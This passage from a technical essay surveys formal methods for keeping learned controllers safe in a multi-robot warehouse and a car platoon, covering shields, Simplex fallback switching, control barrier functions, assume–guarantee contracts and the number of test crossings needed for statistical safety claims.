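The first round removes the state in which both robots are committed, because both will be inside one step later. It also removes the two states in which one robot is committed and the other is inside, because the second robot may still be there when the first arrives. Five states remain: one with both robots waiting, two with one committed and the other waiting, and two with one inside and the other waiting. In each of these, holding the waiting robots back keeps the system among the five, so the second round removes nothing. These five states are the greatest fixed point of the rule, which is the largest set of safe states in which the system can remain forever.

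The shield blocks exactly the commands that could lead out of this set. It never lets both robots go at once, it holds a waiting robot while the other is committed or inside, and it allows every other command. The five states match those found by hand for the reservation protocol, so the computation has in effect derived the reservation rule from R1 and the robots' braking behaviour. If the robots needed two steps to stop, the computation would need one more round.

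Checking only for immediate violations would not be enough, because two committed robots may not have violated anything yet even though no command can prevent a violation. Bou-Ammar, Jaber and Nassar, in *Correctness-by-learning of infinite-state component-based systems*, point out that RE-BIP, an earlier enforcement tool, fails in states like this because it looks only one step ahead. They propose learning the enforcer instead, and guarantee that it avoids bad states if the number of states is finite. For infinitely many states, they use a neural network to estimate which steps are safe, and concede that this version, unlike RE-BIP, is not sound. A learned enforcer therefore needs its own proof, which is the problem the shield was supposed to solve.

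Alshiekh and colleagues use a 100-litre water tank to illustrate the need to plan ahead. Up to two litres a second flow in when the valve is open, and between zero and one litre a second flows out. After each change, the valve must stay as set for three seconds. If a learned controller opened the valve at 94 litres, six more litres could flow in before the controller was allowed to close it. The shield therefore blocks opening the valve above 93 litres, even though the tank is not yet full. The game used to compute this shield has 602 states.

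Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields are correct and interfere as little as possible, meaning that a shield blocks an action only if the action could lead to a violation in some environment consistent with the model. The shield can act before the learned policy, giving it a list of permitted actions, or after it, replacing forbidden ones. The second arrangement works even with a policy already trained without a shield. In either case, the shield must stay in place after training. In the second, for instance, the policy may never learn to avoid the actions the shield corrects.

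Their experiments measured what this costs in performance:

| Task | What the shield prevented | Time to compute it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot on a 9 × 9 grid | Hitting walls, staying on a bomb for more than two steps | 2 s | Faster learning than without a shield |
| Robot on a 15 × 9 grid with a moving opponent | Hitting walls or the opponent | 0.6 s | One shielded variant found the best path, the others did not |
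| Simulated car driving round a block | Hitting a wall | 2 s | No crashes, while the unshielded car still crashed at the end of training |
| Seaquest, an Atari submarine game | Running out of oxygen, surfacing too early | – | Same score, no violations |
| Water tank | Overflowing, running dry, switching the valve too soon | Under 1 s | Best policy reached much sooner |

Shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones in every task, probably because they lost no time to disasters. On the larger grid, the successful variant let the policy submit three actions in order of preference. The shield executed the first safe one, and the policy received no penalty for the rejected ones. However, these are small simulations, and for the two grids the shield had an exact model of the surroundings. The results do not show that a shield would not reduce performance in a warehouse, where a cautious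 model would have to allow for the slowest braking on the dirtiest floor.

The engineer must also have the model in advance. It can be coarse, but it must include everything the surroundings might do. In the game, any departure from the model counts as a win for the system, so the guarantee ends there. If a robot skids on spilled oil and takes three steps to stop when the model allows for only one, the shield may have intervened too late.

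The size of the joint state space is the other limit on shielding. Fifty robots with three positions each have 3⁵⁰, or about 7 × 10²³, joint states at a single junction, so designers look for ways to give each agent its own shield.

A shield for R1 does not guarantee R2, because both robots can wait forever without leaving the five safe states. A shield that replaces actions may even cause the delay, because the construction allows any fixed choice of replacement. If both robots keep trying to go and the shield always holds back robot 2, robot 2 never delivers its parcel. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is part of current research on shields that preserve liveness. *It's Time to Play Safe* (2020) extends shields to timed systems, which would suit a version of R2 with a deadline.

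### Handing over to a simpler controller

Speed and distance vary continuously, so an engineer has to divide them into steps before using the game. The Simplex architecture avoids this. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes its parts: a primary controller that nobody has fully verified, a monitor that checks for imminent violations, a fallback controller, and a switch between the two controllers. The primary controller may be a neural network, complicated software or a human pilot. In Auto GCAS, a system that keeps fighter aircraft from flying into the ground, the fallback is a fixed manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and then pulls up.

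The whole guarantee depends on switching early enough. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines the recoverable states as a set R of permitted states such that the fallback controller, started anywhere in R, stays in R. Let τ be the time between two decisions of the monitor, and L the fastest rate at which the state can change. Within one interval, the state can move by at most Lτ. The usual rule follows from this:

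the learned controller may continue only if every state within Lτ of the present one lies in R.

If the condition holds, the system will still be in R at the next decision, whatever the learned controller does in between. If the condition fails, the fallback takes over immediately, while the system is still in R. A system that starts in R and follows this rule therefore never leaves R, so being in R is an invariant, like the one for the junction.

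For a robot that approaches a junction without a reservation, the state consists of its speed v and its distance d from the stop line. Suppose it can speed up or brake by 1 metre per second every second. It then needs v²/2 metres to stop, so R contains the states with d ≥ v²/2. At worst, the learned controller accelerates for the whole interval. The speed is then v + τ, and the robot has come closer by vτ + τ²/2. Putting these values into the condition for R gives

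d − vτ − τ²/2 ≥ (v + τ)²/2.

At 1 metre per second, with ten decisions a second, the learned controller may stay in control until the robot is 0.71 metres from the line. A robot at that speed needs 0.5 metres to stop, so the precaution adds 21 centimetres. With only one decision per second, the fallback would have to take over at 3.5 metres. A slow monitor makes the system overcautious, even if the learned controller never does anything wrong.

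Experiments suggest the margin can be small. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) tested neural controllers on a realistic model of a microgrid, a small local power network with several kinds of energy source. Control switched only shortly before a violation would have become unavoidable, and the safety properties held even when an attacker manipulated the neural controller's inputs.

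Performance also depends on what happens after the switch. In the traditional design, the fallback never hands control back, so a single bad command would leave a warehouse robot with its simple controller for the rest of the day. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) added a rule for returning control to the neural controller and retrained it on the situations that had triggered the switch. They tested this on a rover crossing a field of obstacles and on an artificial pancreas.

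A fallback for one robot is easy to verify, because a robot that stands still does not drive into a junction. Verifying a fallback for several moving machines is harder. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, showed that checks during operation can replace the advance proof of the fallback. The learned controller may act only if the system has already computed a safe way out from the resulting state. Otherwise, the system follows the last plan that passed the check. The fallback can therefore be a neural network too, since the guarantee depends on the checked plan and not on the component that proposed it. Mehmood and colleagues proved the design safe and used it to keep groups of simulated F-16 aircraft from colliding, even though the neural controllers occasionally gave unsafe commands.

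A Simplex system depends on knowing how fast the state can change, which states the fallback can recover from, and what state the system is in during operation. An error in any of these can make it switch to the fallback too late. The fallback may also meet one requirement but fail another. For example, if it stops all fifty robots, they satisfy R1 but deliver nothing.

Engineers still extend the architecture, for example to several candidate controllers in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026). *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) applies the pattern to whole aerospace engineering workflows. Learned models propose actions, a rules engine checks them against hard limits, and validated physics software makes the final decision. MSBAI, the company behind the system, reports that the design does not reduce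 accuracy, citing the highest score of five methods at assessing collision risks in orbit. MSBAI is reporting on its own product, but its result agrees with the shield experiments, in which the safeguard did not lower the score either.

### Correcting a command instead of replacing it

A switch is abrupt. A robot commanded to move slightly too fast needs only a slightly lower speed, not emergency braking. Control barrier functions provide this kind of correction.

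Let h(x) be a function of the state x that is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of danger. The filter requires every command to satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. The margin h may shrink, but the closer it gets to zero, the more slowly it must do so. It follows that h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−αt), so a margin that starts positive stays positive. If every safe state has at least one feasible command that satisfies the inequality, h is a control barrier function.

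The filter then looks for the smallest correction. Given the learned command u_L, it chooses the command u that

minimises |u − u_L|² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh.

For many machines, the rate of change depends linearly on the command: dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u. The requirement then has the form a·u ≥ b, with a = ∇h·g and b = −∇h·f − αh, and the solution needs no search. If u_L satisfies the requirement, it passes unchanged. Otherwise the filter sends

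u = u_L + (b − a·u_L)·a/|a|².

For the robot at the stop line, h can be the distance d. If the command u is the speed, then dh/dt = −u, and the requirement becomes u ≤ αd. With α = 1 per second, at one metre from the line the filter would reduce a command of 1.5 metres per second to 1 metre per second. At three metres it would change nothing, because the limit would be 3 metres per second and the robot's top speed is 2 metres per second.

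This filter is flawed because it can require harder braking than the robot can manage. Two metres from the line, a robot at top speed would have to slow down by 2 metres per second every second to keep satisfying u ≤ d, but its brakes manage only half of that. The function d is therefore not a valid barrier function for this robot with α = 1. With α = 0.5 the brakes suffice, but the robot has to start slowing down four metres away. From there it takes 7.4 seconds to come within 10 centimetres of the line, compared with 2.6 seconds for a robot that drives at full speed and brakes as late as possible. If the reservation comes through in the meantime, the filter has delayed the robot by several seconds. The function h = d − v²/2, which is zero on the edge of the recoverable set from the Simplex example, avoids most of this delay because it takes speed into account. The main difficulty is finding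 a good h, which requires a model of how the machine moves.

For two robots at positions p₁ and p₂, a natural choice is h = |p₁ − p₂|² − r², where r is the smallest permitted distance. This matches the collision-avoidance condition in the survey *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). With this choice, the filter corrects the velocities along the line between the robots. If two robots drive straight at each other in an aisle, both slow down and end up face to face. They don't collide, but neither delivers its parcel because no correction pushes either robot sideways. The survey lists combined guarantees of safety and liveness among the open problems.

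The survey groups barrier functions, shields and similar filters together and compares them with other ways of making robot teams safe. It finds that the assumptions behind the filters' guarantees also hold in practice, but that the filters need a known model of the robots' motion. Reinforcement learning with safety constraints needs no such model, but according to the survey its guarantees hold only in theory. This comparison is fair, since a filter's designer supplies the knowledge of how the robots move, so safety doesn't depend on the learned component getting it right.

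### Proving the decisions and assuming the rest

*Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (Kamali, Dennis and colleagues, 2016) divides the system differently. In a platoon, a professional driver steers the first vehicle and the others follow automatically at short distances. Each vehicle has a hand-written agent with beliefs, goals and plans that decides when to join, when to leave and when to switch on automatic control. Conventional controllers handle the speed and steering. Nothing in this system was learned, but the way the paper divides the proof shows where a learned component could go.

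A vehicle requests permission from the leader to join. The leader tells the vehicle behind the chosen place to open a gap of about 17 metres and then sends its agreement. The joining vehicle's driver changes lane by hand, the automatic speed control closes the distance to the vehicle ahead, and automatic steering starts when that distance is less than 20 metres. Mistakes in this sequence are dangerous even if every controller works perfectly.

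Kamali and colleagues first checked the agent's actual program with AJPF, a model checker for agent programs. AJPF tried every combination of perceptions and messages the agent might receive, which took around 12 hours. The check proved that a vehicle that never believes it has the leader's agreement never starts to change lane. It also proved that a vehicle never switches on automatic steering unless it believes it is close enough to the vehicle ahead.

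AJPF was too slow for the whole platoon and could not handle time, so Kamali and colleagues built a second, simpler model by hand. It represented a leader and three followers, with clocks but without the agents' internal reasoning. Uppaal, a model checker for timed systems, verified the model's properties in less than three seconds, including that joining takes between 50 and 90 seconds and leaving between 30 and 50. Kamali and colleagues also proved that the two sets of results together hold for the combined system, as long as both simplified models are faithful.

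The assumptions are substantial. Vehicles always adjust their gaps within 5 to 15 seconds, the leader handles one request at a time, and switching the steering takes no time. Kamali and colleagues left the speed and steering controllers to standard control theory. *Formal Verification of Platoon Control Strategies* (2018) addresses that layer separately, with formal models of the controllers.

The verified agent has no procedure for tolerating a short message delay or for dissolving the platoon after a long one, though a platoon on a real motorway would need both. When Kamali and colleagues considered adding these procedures, the number of states grew so much that AJPF could no longer verify any property.

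Because AJPF tried all combinations of perceptions, a neural network could supply the beliefs without affecting the proof. But the proved properties are about what the agent believes. A similar proof for the warehouse would show that the junction's controller never frees a reservation unless it believes the junction is empty. The five-step collision in the first section doesn't violate this property, because the controller believed the camera. A verified decision layer guarantees only that the agent makes no bad decision given its information, which is much weaker than R1.

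The proof would also not hold if the learned component were elsewhere in the agent. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) surveys such agents with learned models in their beliefs, goals, plans and actions, and reports dozens of new frameworks every year. If a network selects the plan instead of supplying the beliefs, it replaces the rules that AJPF verified, and the system then needs a shield between the network's choice and the vehicle.

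### Learning that only removes behaviour

A system can also restrict what the component learns, instead of relying on something else to catch its mistakes. Gordon (2000), in *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, considers agents whose plans are finite automata, that is, states with conditions for moving from one to the next. A model checker verifies the plans before the agents start work. The agents then change their plans as they learn, and Gordon asks which changes require a new proof.

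Deleting a transition never does, and neither does narrowing the condition under which the agent takes it. If M′ is the plan after such a change, every behaviour of M′ was already a behaviour of M, so

B(M′) ⊆ B(M) ⊆ P.

This works for every property P and also for several agents that learn independently. In Gordon's example, one rover on another planet collects samples, a second carries them to a lander, and the lander transmits data to Earth. Engineers have proved that the second rover never delivers while the lander is transmitting. If the transmitter breaks, the lander can delete the action "transmit" from its plan, and the engineers don't have to check anything again.

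Redirecting a transition is riskier. If a single agent moves a condition from one transition to another that already exists, it reaches no new states, so every property of the form "this never happens" still holds. Properties of the form "every request eventually gets an answer" may fail, because the change can create a loop in which the agent stays forever. With several agents, "never" properties can fail too. Gordon shows that when the lander stays in its transmitting state instead of moving on to receive, the team can enter a combination of states that it could not reach before. New transitions always require a new check. Gordon developed methods that recheck only the affected part, and reports that one of them was up to half a billion times faster than rechecking from scratch.

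The safe half of this result applies to everyday routing in the warehouse. Suppose engineers have verified a model in which a robot may take any open aisle. A route policy that learns to prefer some aisles, or to avoid one at busy times, only chooses among behaviours that the proof already covers. Learning with a shield that lists the permitted actions works for the same reason.

If learning deletes too much from a plan, the plan may allow no continuing behaviour at all and still meet the guarantee, because the empty set is a subset of every P. For example, a robot that has unlearned every route out of the loading bay would formally satisfy R2. Gordon notes that the learner has to check separately that the plan still allows some behaviour. Restriction also rules out the discoveries people use learning to make. If the best route runs through a door that the model doesn't contain, the policy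 will not find it.

### Who tells the shield where the robots are?

A shield needs to be given which robots are inside the junction, a Simplex monitor needs d and v, and a barrier function needs the positions. If the learned camera network supplies these inputs, they contain its errors. When the network reports "empty" while a robot is inside, the shield treats the state as "both waiting" and lets the next robot go, which is correct under its rules. R1 is then again only as reliable as assumption A, that the network never reports an occupied junction as empty.

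The experiments on shields did not test this. In Seaquest, the learned policy received only screen images, but Alshiekh and colleagues computed the shield's inputs from the simulator's internal state. The shield therefore always received the exact depth and oxygen level, and a warehouse has no comparable source of exact values.

Using a second network to check the first is a weak remedy because both may fail on the same unfamiliar scene. Grosvenor and colleagues similarly argue that a model can be confidently wrong in conditions it has never encountered, and that a judge based on the same model has the same blind spots.

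A physical interlock can enforce R1 without relying on the camera. For example, the owner could install weight-sensitive plates in the floor of each junction and wire them to barriers at its entrances. The barriers let one robot through at a time and stay closed while anything rests on the plates, whatever the camera network reports. The plates can fail too, but they don't have to interpret unfamiliar scenes, and engineers can test them with a known weight and wire them so that a broken cable keeps the barrier closed. R1 then depends on assumptions about plates, barriers and brakes, each of which somebody can check.

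In this design, the camera network can still predict which junctions will soon be free so that robots choose better routes. Mistakes in these predictions affect only R2 and R3. The network can also veto opening the barriers, for example if it detects a ladder leaning across the junction that the plates would miss. Letting the network open the junction endangered R1, but a veto only removes behaviour, so by Gordon's argument it cannot violate R1 or any other safety property that held without it. If the network wrongly reports that the junction is empty, the interlock still controls the barriers, and if it wrongly reports that the junction is occupied, the robots are delayed.

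This arrangement costs money at every junction, and many requirements can't be checked with a device like a floor plate. No such device can detect whether a pedestrian is about to step off the kerb, for example. When the learned component is the only source of the information the guarantee needs, a shield cannot make the guarantee hard, and the engineers have to measure how often the component is wrong.

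### The cost of proving the conventional part

All these designs require proofs about conventional components instead of the network, so they are attractive only if those components are practical to verify. Computing time was about two seconds or less for the shields and less than three seconds for the timed platoon model, but 12 hours for the program of a single platoon agent. The difference arises mainly because the shields and the timed model are small abstractions, whereas AJPF executes the agent's real program and follows its beliefs and goals through every combination of inputs.

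People's time is harder to count. Somebody has to write the specification, decide which behaviour of the environment the model must include, and make sure the model matches the code. Kamali and colleagues checked that match by extracting properties from their timed model and verifying them on the agent's program, and they hoped to automate this step later.

Language models that write formal proofs could reduce part of this effort, for example by suggesting invariants. Nobody needs to trust the suggestions, because a small conventional program can check each proof and reject any that are wrong. A shield divides the work in the same way, with a verified component deciding whether to accept what a learned component proposes.

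The saving would not extend to the specification or to the model of the surroundings. A proof checker accepts a correct proof of the wrong statement, so a gap like the one in IronFleet's specification would remain whether a person or a learned model wrote the proof. For the junction, the proof is already short enough to do by hand, and most of the time goes into finding out how far a loaded robot rolls on a dusty floor.

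## How can a guarantee be kept when each agent checks only its own actions?

The shield for R1 monitors both robots at once, so it can hold one back while the other is on its way into the junction. Such a joint shield soon becomes too large to compute as robots are added. On a floor of 20 cells, two robots have 400 joint states and ten have about 10¹³. If each robot can wait or move in four directions, ten robots have almost ten million joint actions to check in every state. In operation, each robot would have to report its position and next move to the shield and wait for an answer before driving on.

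In *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) tried to compute a joint shield for three cars driving in a line, only two of which had learned policies. They stopped after 12 hours, when the computation was less than 3 per cent complete. At that rate it would have taken more than two weeks.

Giving each robot a small shield that uses only that robot's observations and blocks only its moves would avoid both problems. This is difficult because R1 applies to pairs of robots.

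### Why each robot's own view is not enough

Suppose each of two robots is either outside the junction (0) or inside it (1). Each robot knows only its own position and chooses whether to drive in. The joint states (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1) are safe, and (1,1) is a collision.

The simplest way to get a shield for robot 1 is to project the safe states onto its position, which gives

{x₁ : (x₁, x₂) is safe for some x₂} = {0, 1}.

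Robot 1's shield classifies being inside as safe because it is safe when robot 2 is outside. Robot 2's shield does the same, so both shields allow "go" and the robots collide. Brorholt and colleagues use an example of this form to show that plain projection is unsound. They replace "for some x₂" with "for every x₂", which leaves only {0}. The robots then never collide, but neither ever crosses.

The robots need an agreement about who goes, and Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2022) gave a method for working out such agreements before the agents start. According to *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026), the method starts in each state from one safe joint action, then adds actions to each agent's list of permitted actions as long as every combination of listed actions is safe. At the junction, it could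 start with both robots waiting and add "go" to robot 1's list. It could not then add "go" to robot 2's list, because both robots could then go. Robot 1 therefore has right of way, and the robots can follow this rule without a radio.

However, each robot must be able to tell the shield's state from its own observations, so robot 2 has to see whether robot 1 has driven in. The split shield is also stricter than the joint one. A joint shield could let whichever robot has the more urgent parcel go first, but two separate lists cannot allow either robot to go without allowing both. Melcer and colleagues later studied agents that see only part of their surroundings, a problem that *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) also addresses.

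*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) keeps joint shields but makes them smaller. Each "factored" shield covers one part of the state space and supervises whichever agents are currently in it. In the warehouse, each junction and its four approaches could have a shield. With at most three robots in these five cells, the shield would have to cover 5³ = 125 joint states, however many robots there are elsewhere. In six small test problems, the shields kept the agents safe during learning without making the learned policies worse. Garg and colleagues note that factoring the shield raised the number of agents on a grid from two to four.

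Robots under the same factored shield still have to communicate with it. Brorholt and colleagues also object that the method saves work only if few agents ever meet. If a dozen robots gather at one packing station, the station's shield has to cover all twelve jointly. A later variant, dynamic shields, merges the shields of agents that come close together. According to Brorholt and colleagues, these shields look only a fixed number of steps ahead, so they do not guarantee safety for all time.

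### A chain of promises

Brorholt and colleagues need no communication during operation. They use assume–guarantee reasoning, in which engineers prove each part correct on assumptions about the others and then show that the others meet these assumptions. Write ⟨A⟩ C ⟨G⟩ for "if A holds, component C guarantees G". For a chain of components, the rule is:

from ⟨true⟩ C₁ ⟨G₁⟩, ⟨G₁⟩ C₂ ⟨G₂⟩, …, ⟨Gₙ₋₁⟩ Cₙ ⟨P⟩

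conclude ⟨true⟩ C₁ ‖ C₂ ‖ … ‖ Cₙ ⟨P⟩,

where ‖ means that the components run together. C₁ assumes nothing, so G₁ holds. This is what C₂ assumes, so G₂ holds too, and so on until P.

In the version for shields, agent i may assume that all agents with lower numbers keep their promises. The engineer removes from the model every action that would break those promises, then computes agent i's shield for the remaining behaviour, using only what agent i can observe. Brorholt and colleagues prove that the team keeps all its promises if every agent has such a shield and the shields together always allow at least one joint action.

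Without an order among the promises, the reasoning can be circular. Suppose both robots at the junction promise N, "there is never a collision", and each relies on the other's promise. The statement ⟨N⟩ robot 1 ⟨N⟩ is true of any robot, even one that always drives straight in, because N follows from N. The same is true of robot 2, so both proofs succeed even if both robots drive in and collide. In the shield computation, the engineer would remove the joint action "both go" because it breaks robot 2's promise, and would then find no reason to stop robot 1 from going. If the promises have an order, the first robot has to keep its promise without relying on any other robot's.

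### Ten cars in a line

The main experiment by Brorholt and colleagues uses a platoon of ten cars, numbered from back to front. The front car accelerates and brakes at random, and learned policies drive the other nine. Once a second, each car brakes, coasts or accelerates. Each of the nine observes its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them. Every gap must stay between 0 and 200 metres, and two cars that touch stop and can no longer be controlled.

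In a line of cars, only the last can guarantee on its own that it will never hit the car ahead. Any other car may be hit from behind, and a wrecked car cannot get out of the way if the car ahead reverses, which this model allows. Car 2's guarantee therefore depends on the assumption that car 1, the last car, never hits it. Car 1 has no car behind it, so it can guarantee this without any assumption. Car 2 can then guarantee that it will not hit car 3, and so on to the front. Brorholt and colleagues point out that human drivers reason in much the same way.

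All nine cars have the same view and the same task, so one shield design, computed in 6.5 seconds, works for all of them. To compare it with a joint shield, Brorholt and colleagues had to go back to three cars and reduce the largest permitted gap to 50 metres. The joint shield then took 78 minutes to compute, and the local one took 3 seconds.

The promises also make learning easier. When several agents learn at once, each must adapt to teammates whose behaviour keeps changing. Brorholt and colleagues instead train one agent, freeze its policy and move on to the next. This works only if no agent's observations depend on an agent trained later. In the platoon, each car reacts to the car ahead, so training runs from front to back, in the opposite direction to the promises. Without the shields, a car could be hit from behind, so its observations would also depend on the car behind it, and no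 suitable training order would exist.

A second experiment used a chemical plant with ten production units. Each unit can open and close its own inflows but cannot stop others from drawing on its tank. No tank may overflow, and the last two must not run dry. Unit 9 cannot guarantee this alone because its outside supplier cannot cover the demand, so the units that feed it must also guarantee that their tanks will not run dry. Computing the shields took less than a second.

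The table shows the costs. In the platoon, the cost is the sum of all gaps over 100 seconds, so lower is better.

| Learning method | Shielded? | Cost in the platoon | Cost in the plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random permitted actions) | Yes | 71,871 | – |
| One policy for all agents | Yes | Slightly below random | 292 |
| One agent after another | Yes | 26,435 | 172 |
| MAPPO, a standard method for teams | No | 16,854 (best run) | 291 (best run) |

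With one reading a second, 26,435 corresponds to an average gap of about 29 metres, and 16,854 to about 19 metres. The best unshielded cars drove closer together, but at the risk of a crash. Many of the other unshielded policies did far worse, with totals above 100,000 because of the penalty for unsafe states. Guaranteeing safety therefore meant wider gaps in the platoon than in the best unshielded run, but it did not worsen performance in the plant.

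Brorholt and colleagues wrote the promises themselves and call finding them "an art". Their method also depends on an order among the agents, such as the natural order of cars in a line. Robots that approach a junction from four sides have no natural order.

### Promises that depend on each other

Adalat and colleagues do without the order. Their contracts consist of one obligation for each agent, (φ₁, …, φₙ), and each agent may rely on all the others. A contract has to pass two checks. The first is that the obligations together imply the requirement Φ on the whole team:

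φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ … ∧ φₙ ⇒ Φ.

The second check is a fixed-point computation like the one for the two-robot shield. A state remains in the set W only if no agent has broken its obligation and each agent i has a non-empty list Rᵢ of actions such that

every combination in R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₙ leads back into W,

whatever the surroundings do. The contract passes if W still contains the starting state when the computation ends. Each agent's shield then permits the actions on its own list.

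The agents can safely rely on each other because the second check covers every combination of permitted actions. If both robots at the junction had "go" on their lists, the lists would fail the check because that combination leads to a collision.

In one test task, Pressure Plate, two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third, the runner, passes through to a goal. Until it gets there, the runner must always have a way back. If the other two might walk off at any moment, the runner's shield has to keep it away from the doors. Under the contract, the other two guarantee that they will stay on their plates until the runner reaches the goal, so the runner's shield can let it through.

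A program searches for the contracts by combining short formulas in temporal logic and keeping the combinations that pass both checks. The table gives the results for the six test tasks and shows where ordinary shields, which must allow for anything the other agents might do, would also have been possible.

| Task | Requirement | Contracts tried | Contracts passed | Ordinary shields possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
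| Car platoon | Gaps stay within limits | 12,001 | 22 | Yes |
| Connector (routes on a grid) | Reserved routes stay clear | 4,097 | 81 | No |
| Flatland (trains) | No deadlock | 4,097 | 337 | Yes |
| Level-Based Foraging | No failed attempt to load food | 4,097 | 390 | Yes |
| Pressure Plate | Runner has a way back | 2 | 1 | Only by keeping the runner from the doors |
| RWARE (warehouse) | No empty robot keeps blocking a loaded one in the queue | 1,369 | 16 | No |

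In every task except RWARE, the search ran up to a preset limit, so there may be better contracts that it never tried.

Teams can get much more done under some safe contracts than under others, so the agents try them out while they learn. They train for a block of five or ten episodes under one contract and record the team's reward. Once they have tried every contract, they choose the contract C with the highest value of

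m_C + β·√(log(1 + N) / N_C),

where m_C is the average reward under C, N_C is the number of blocks spent on C, N is the total number of blocks, and β is a constant. Older blocks count for less, because the agents have improved since then. The second term favours contracts that the agents have seldom used. A poor choice costs reward but not safety, since every contract on the list has passed both checks.

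Adalat and colleagues compared 15 learning methods, with three runs for each setting. Where ordinary shields were possible, agents with contracts got more reward than agents with ordinary shields, and came close to the reward of a shielded team under central control. Training took about as long as with ordinary shields, not counting the time spent searching for contracts.

These tasks had only two or three learning agents, and I doubt the method would scale much further in its present form. The second check covers the team's joint states, so ten robots on 20 cells would again mean 10¹³ states. Brorholt and colleagues could shield nine cars because they computed the shield from a single car's view.

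For the junction, an engineer can avoid the search by writing the contract by hand. Each robot stops at the entrance and follows two rules. It doesn't start while another robot is inside or on its way in, and it waits if a robot with a higher number is standing at another entrance. Two robots can be inside together only if one of them broke a rule. If one started after the other, the later one broke the first rule. If they started at the same moment, the one with the lower number broke the second. The contract therefore guarantees R1 for any number of robots. The robots need to see all the entrances and read each other's numbers. Robot 1 may also wait forever at a busy junction, so R2 still needs a fairer rule.

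### Learned barrier functions for large teams

Teams can also divide up control barrier functions, the safety margins h that limit how fast a robot may approach danger, so that each robot's function depends on its own state and the neighbours it can sense. This makes a good h even harder to find, because the limits for different neighbours can conflict. A robot between two others in an aisle may have to speed up to avoid the one behind and slow down to avoid the one ahead.

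Garg and colleagues describe methods that train one neural network to represent h and another to choose the commands. For each sampled state, training penalises the amount by which the state violates the barrier condition,

max(0, −αh − dh/dt).

Further penalties apply if h is positive in an unsafe state or negative in a safe one, and if the commands differ too much from those of a controller that steers towards the goal.

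In the graph version, which Zhang, Garg and Fan published in 2023, each robot is a node linked to its neighbours. Every robot runs a copy of the same graph neural network, which can process any number of neighbours, so a larger team needs no new training. According to Garg and colleagues, learned functions of this kind, trained with a few tens of agents, have worked in teams of thousands. These teams are far larger than any that the shields above have handled.

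But a training loss of zero shows only that no sampled state violated the condition, whereas the safety theorem requires the condition to hold in every state. Garg and colleagues report that safety rates are generally very low in large teams if the robots only follow the learned policy. Therefore, when the condition fails while driving, the robots also adjust their commands in small steps to reduce the violation. To do this, they need to know their neighbours' commands as well. A proof about the trained network could still provide a hard guarantee, but the verification tools available in 2023 could not handle graph neural networks.

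Until someone supplies such a proof, the guarantee is soft. It rests on safety rates measured in tests, and those rates may depend on the size of the team. Garg and colleagues cite simpler policies, trained only with a penalty for collisions, that had perfect records in small teams but violation rates above 3 per cent in larger ones (8 agents in one study and 20 in another). The warehouse owner should therefore not rely on a test with ten robots to predict how safe fifty will be.

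### Agents that join, leave or ignore the contract

The proofs about shields and contracts assume that every agent stays within its permitted actions. A learned policy cannot break this assumption while its shield is running, but a robot with a faulty shield can, and so can a forklift with a human driver. When each agent's guarantee depends on another's, one failure can affect many agents. If car 1 hits car 2, car 2 can no longer guarantee that it won't collide with car 3, so car 3 loses the assumption behind its own guarantee.

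The platoon proof also assumes a fixed team that starts in a safe state. A car that joins at the back from a safe distance fits into the proof, because it becomes the new first link and depends on no other car. A car that cuts into the middle may leave the car behind it too little room to brake. If a car leaves, two gaps of 120 metres become one of 240 metres, which breaks the upper limit even though every car met its own guarantee.

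Changing the contract is risky for a similar reason. Adalat and colleagues' guarantee requires all agents to switch together between episodes, but a warehouse that runs day and night has no episodes. Suppose the old contract gives robot 1 right of way and the new one gives it to robot 2. If robot 2 receives the update a second earlier, both robots have right of way for that second. The operator would have to stop the robots in a state that the new contract covers and restart them only when they all have the new contract.

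Engineers can treat an agent that makes no promises as part of the environment, as Brorholt and colleagues do with the front car. The other agents' shields then allow for every action that agent could take in the model. This makes the other agents more cautious, and it protects them only from dangers they can avoid. For example, a shield cannot stop a forklift from driving into a parked robot. Garg and colleagues list changing teams, message delays and malicious agents among the open problems in verification. The barriers with floor plates at the junctions have an advantage over any contract because they also stop vehicles that never agreed to one.

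## How much evidence does a statistical guarantee need?

If a guarantee depends on how often a learned component is wrong, engineers have to measure the component's error rate. Frequent errors show up quickly in a test, but measuring the rate of errors as rare as collisions should be can take longer than the lifetime of the warehouse.

### Counting crossings without a violation

Suppose the robots make n crossings in a trial and never violate R1. If every crossing has the same probability p of a violation, independently of the others, the chance of such a clean trial is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a violation rate of p or more with confidence 1 − d, the engineers need a trial so long that a system this bad would pass it with a probability of only d:

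(1 − p)ⁿ = d, hence n = ln(d)/ln(1 − p).

For d = 0.05 and a small p, n is close to 3/p. The table applies the formula to the warehouse, with its 50,000 crossings a day.

| Claim, with 95 per cent confidence | Limit per crossing | Clean crossings needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most one violation per thousand crossings | 10⁻³ | 2,995 | 1.4 hours |
| At most one violation per million crossings | 10⁻⁶ | 3.0 million | 60 days |
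| Yearly chance of a violation at most 10 per cent | 5.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 519 million | 28 years |
| Yearly chance of a violation at most 1 per cent | 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 5.4 billion | 298 years |

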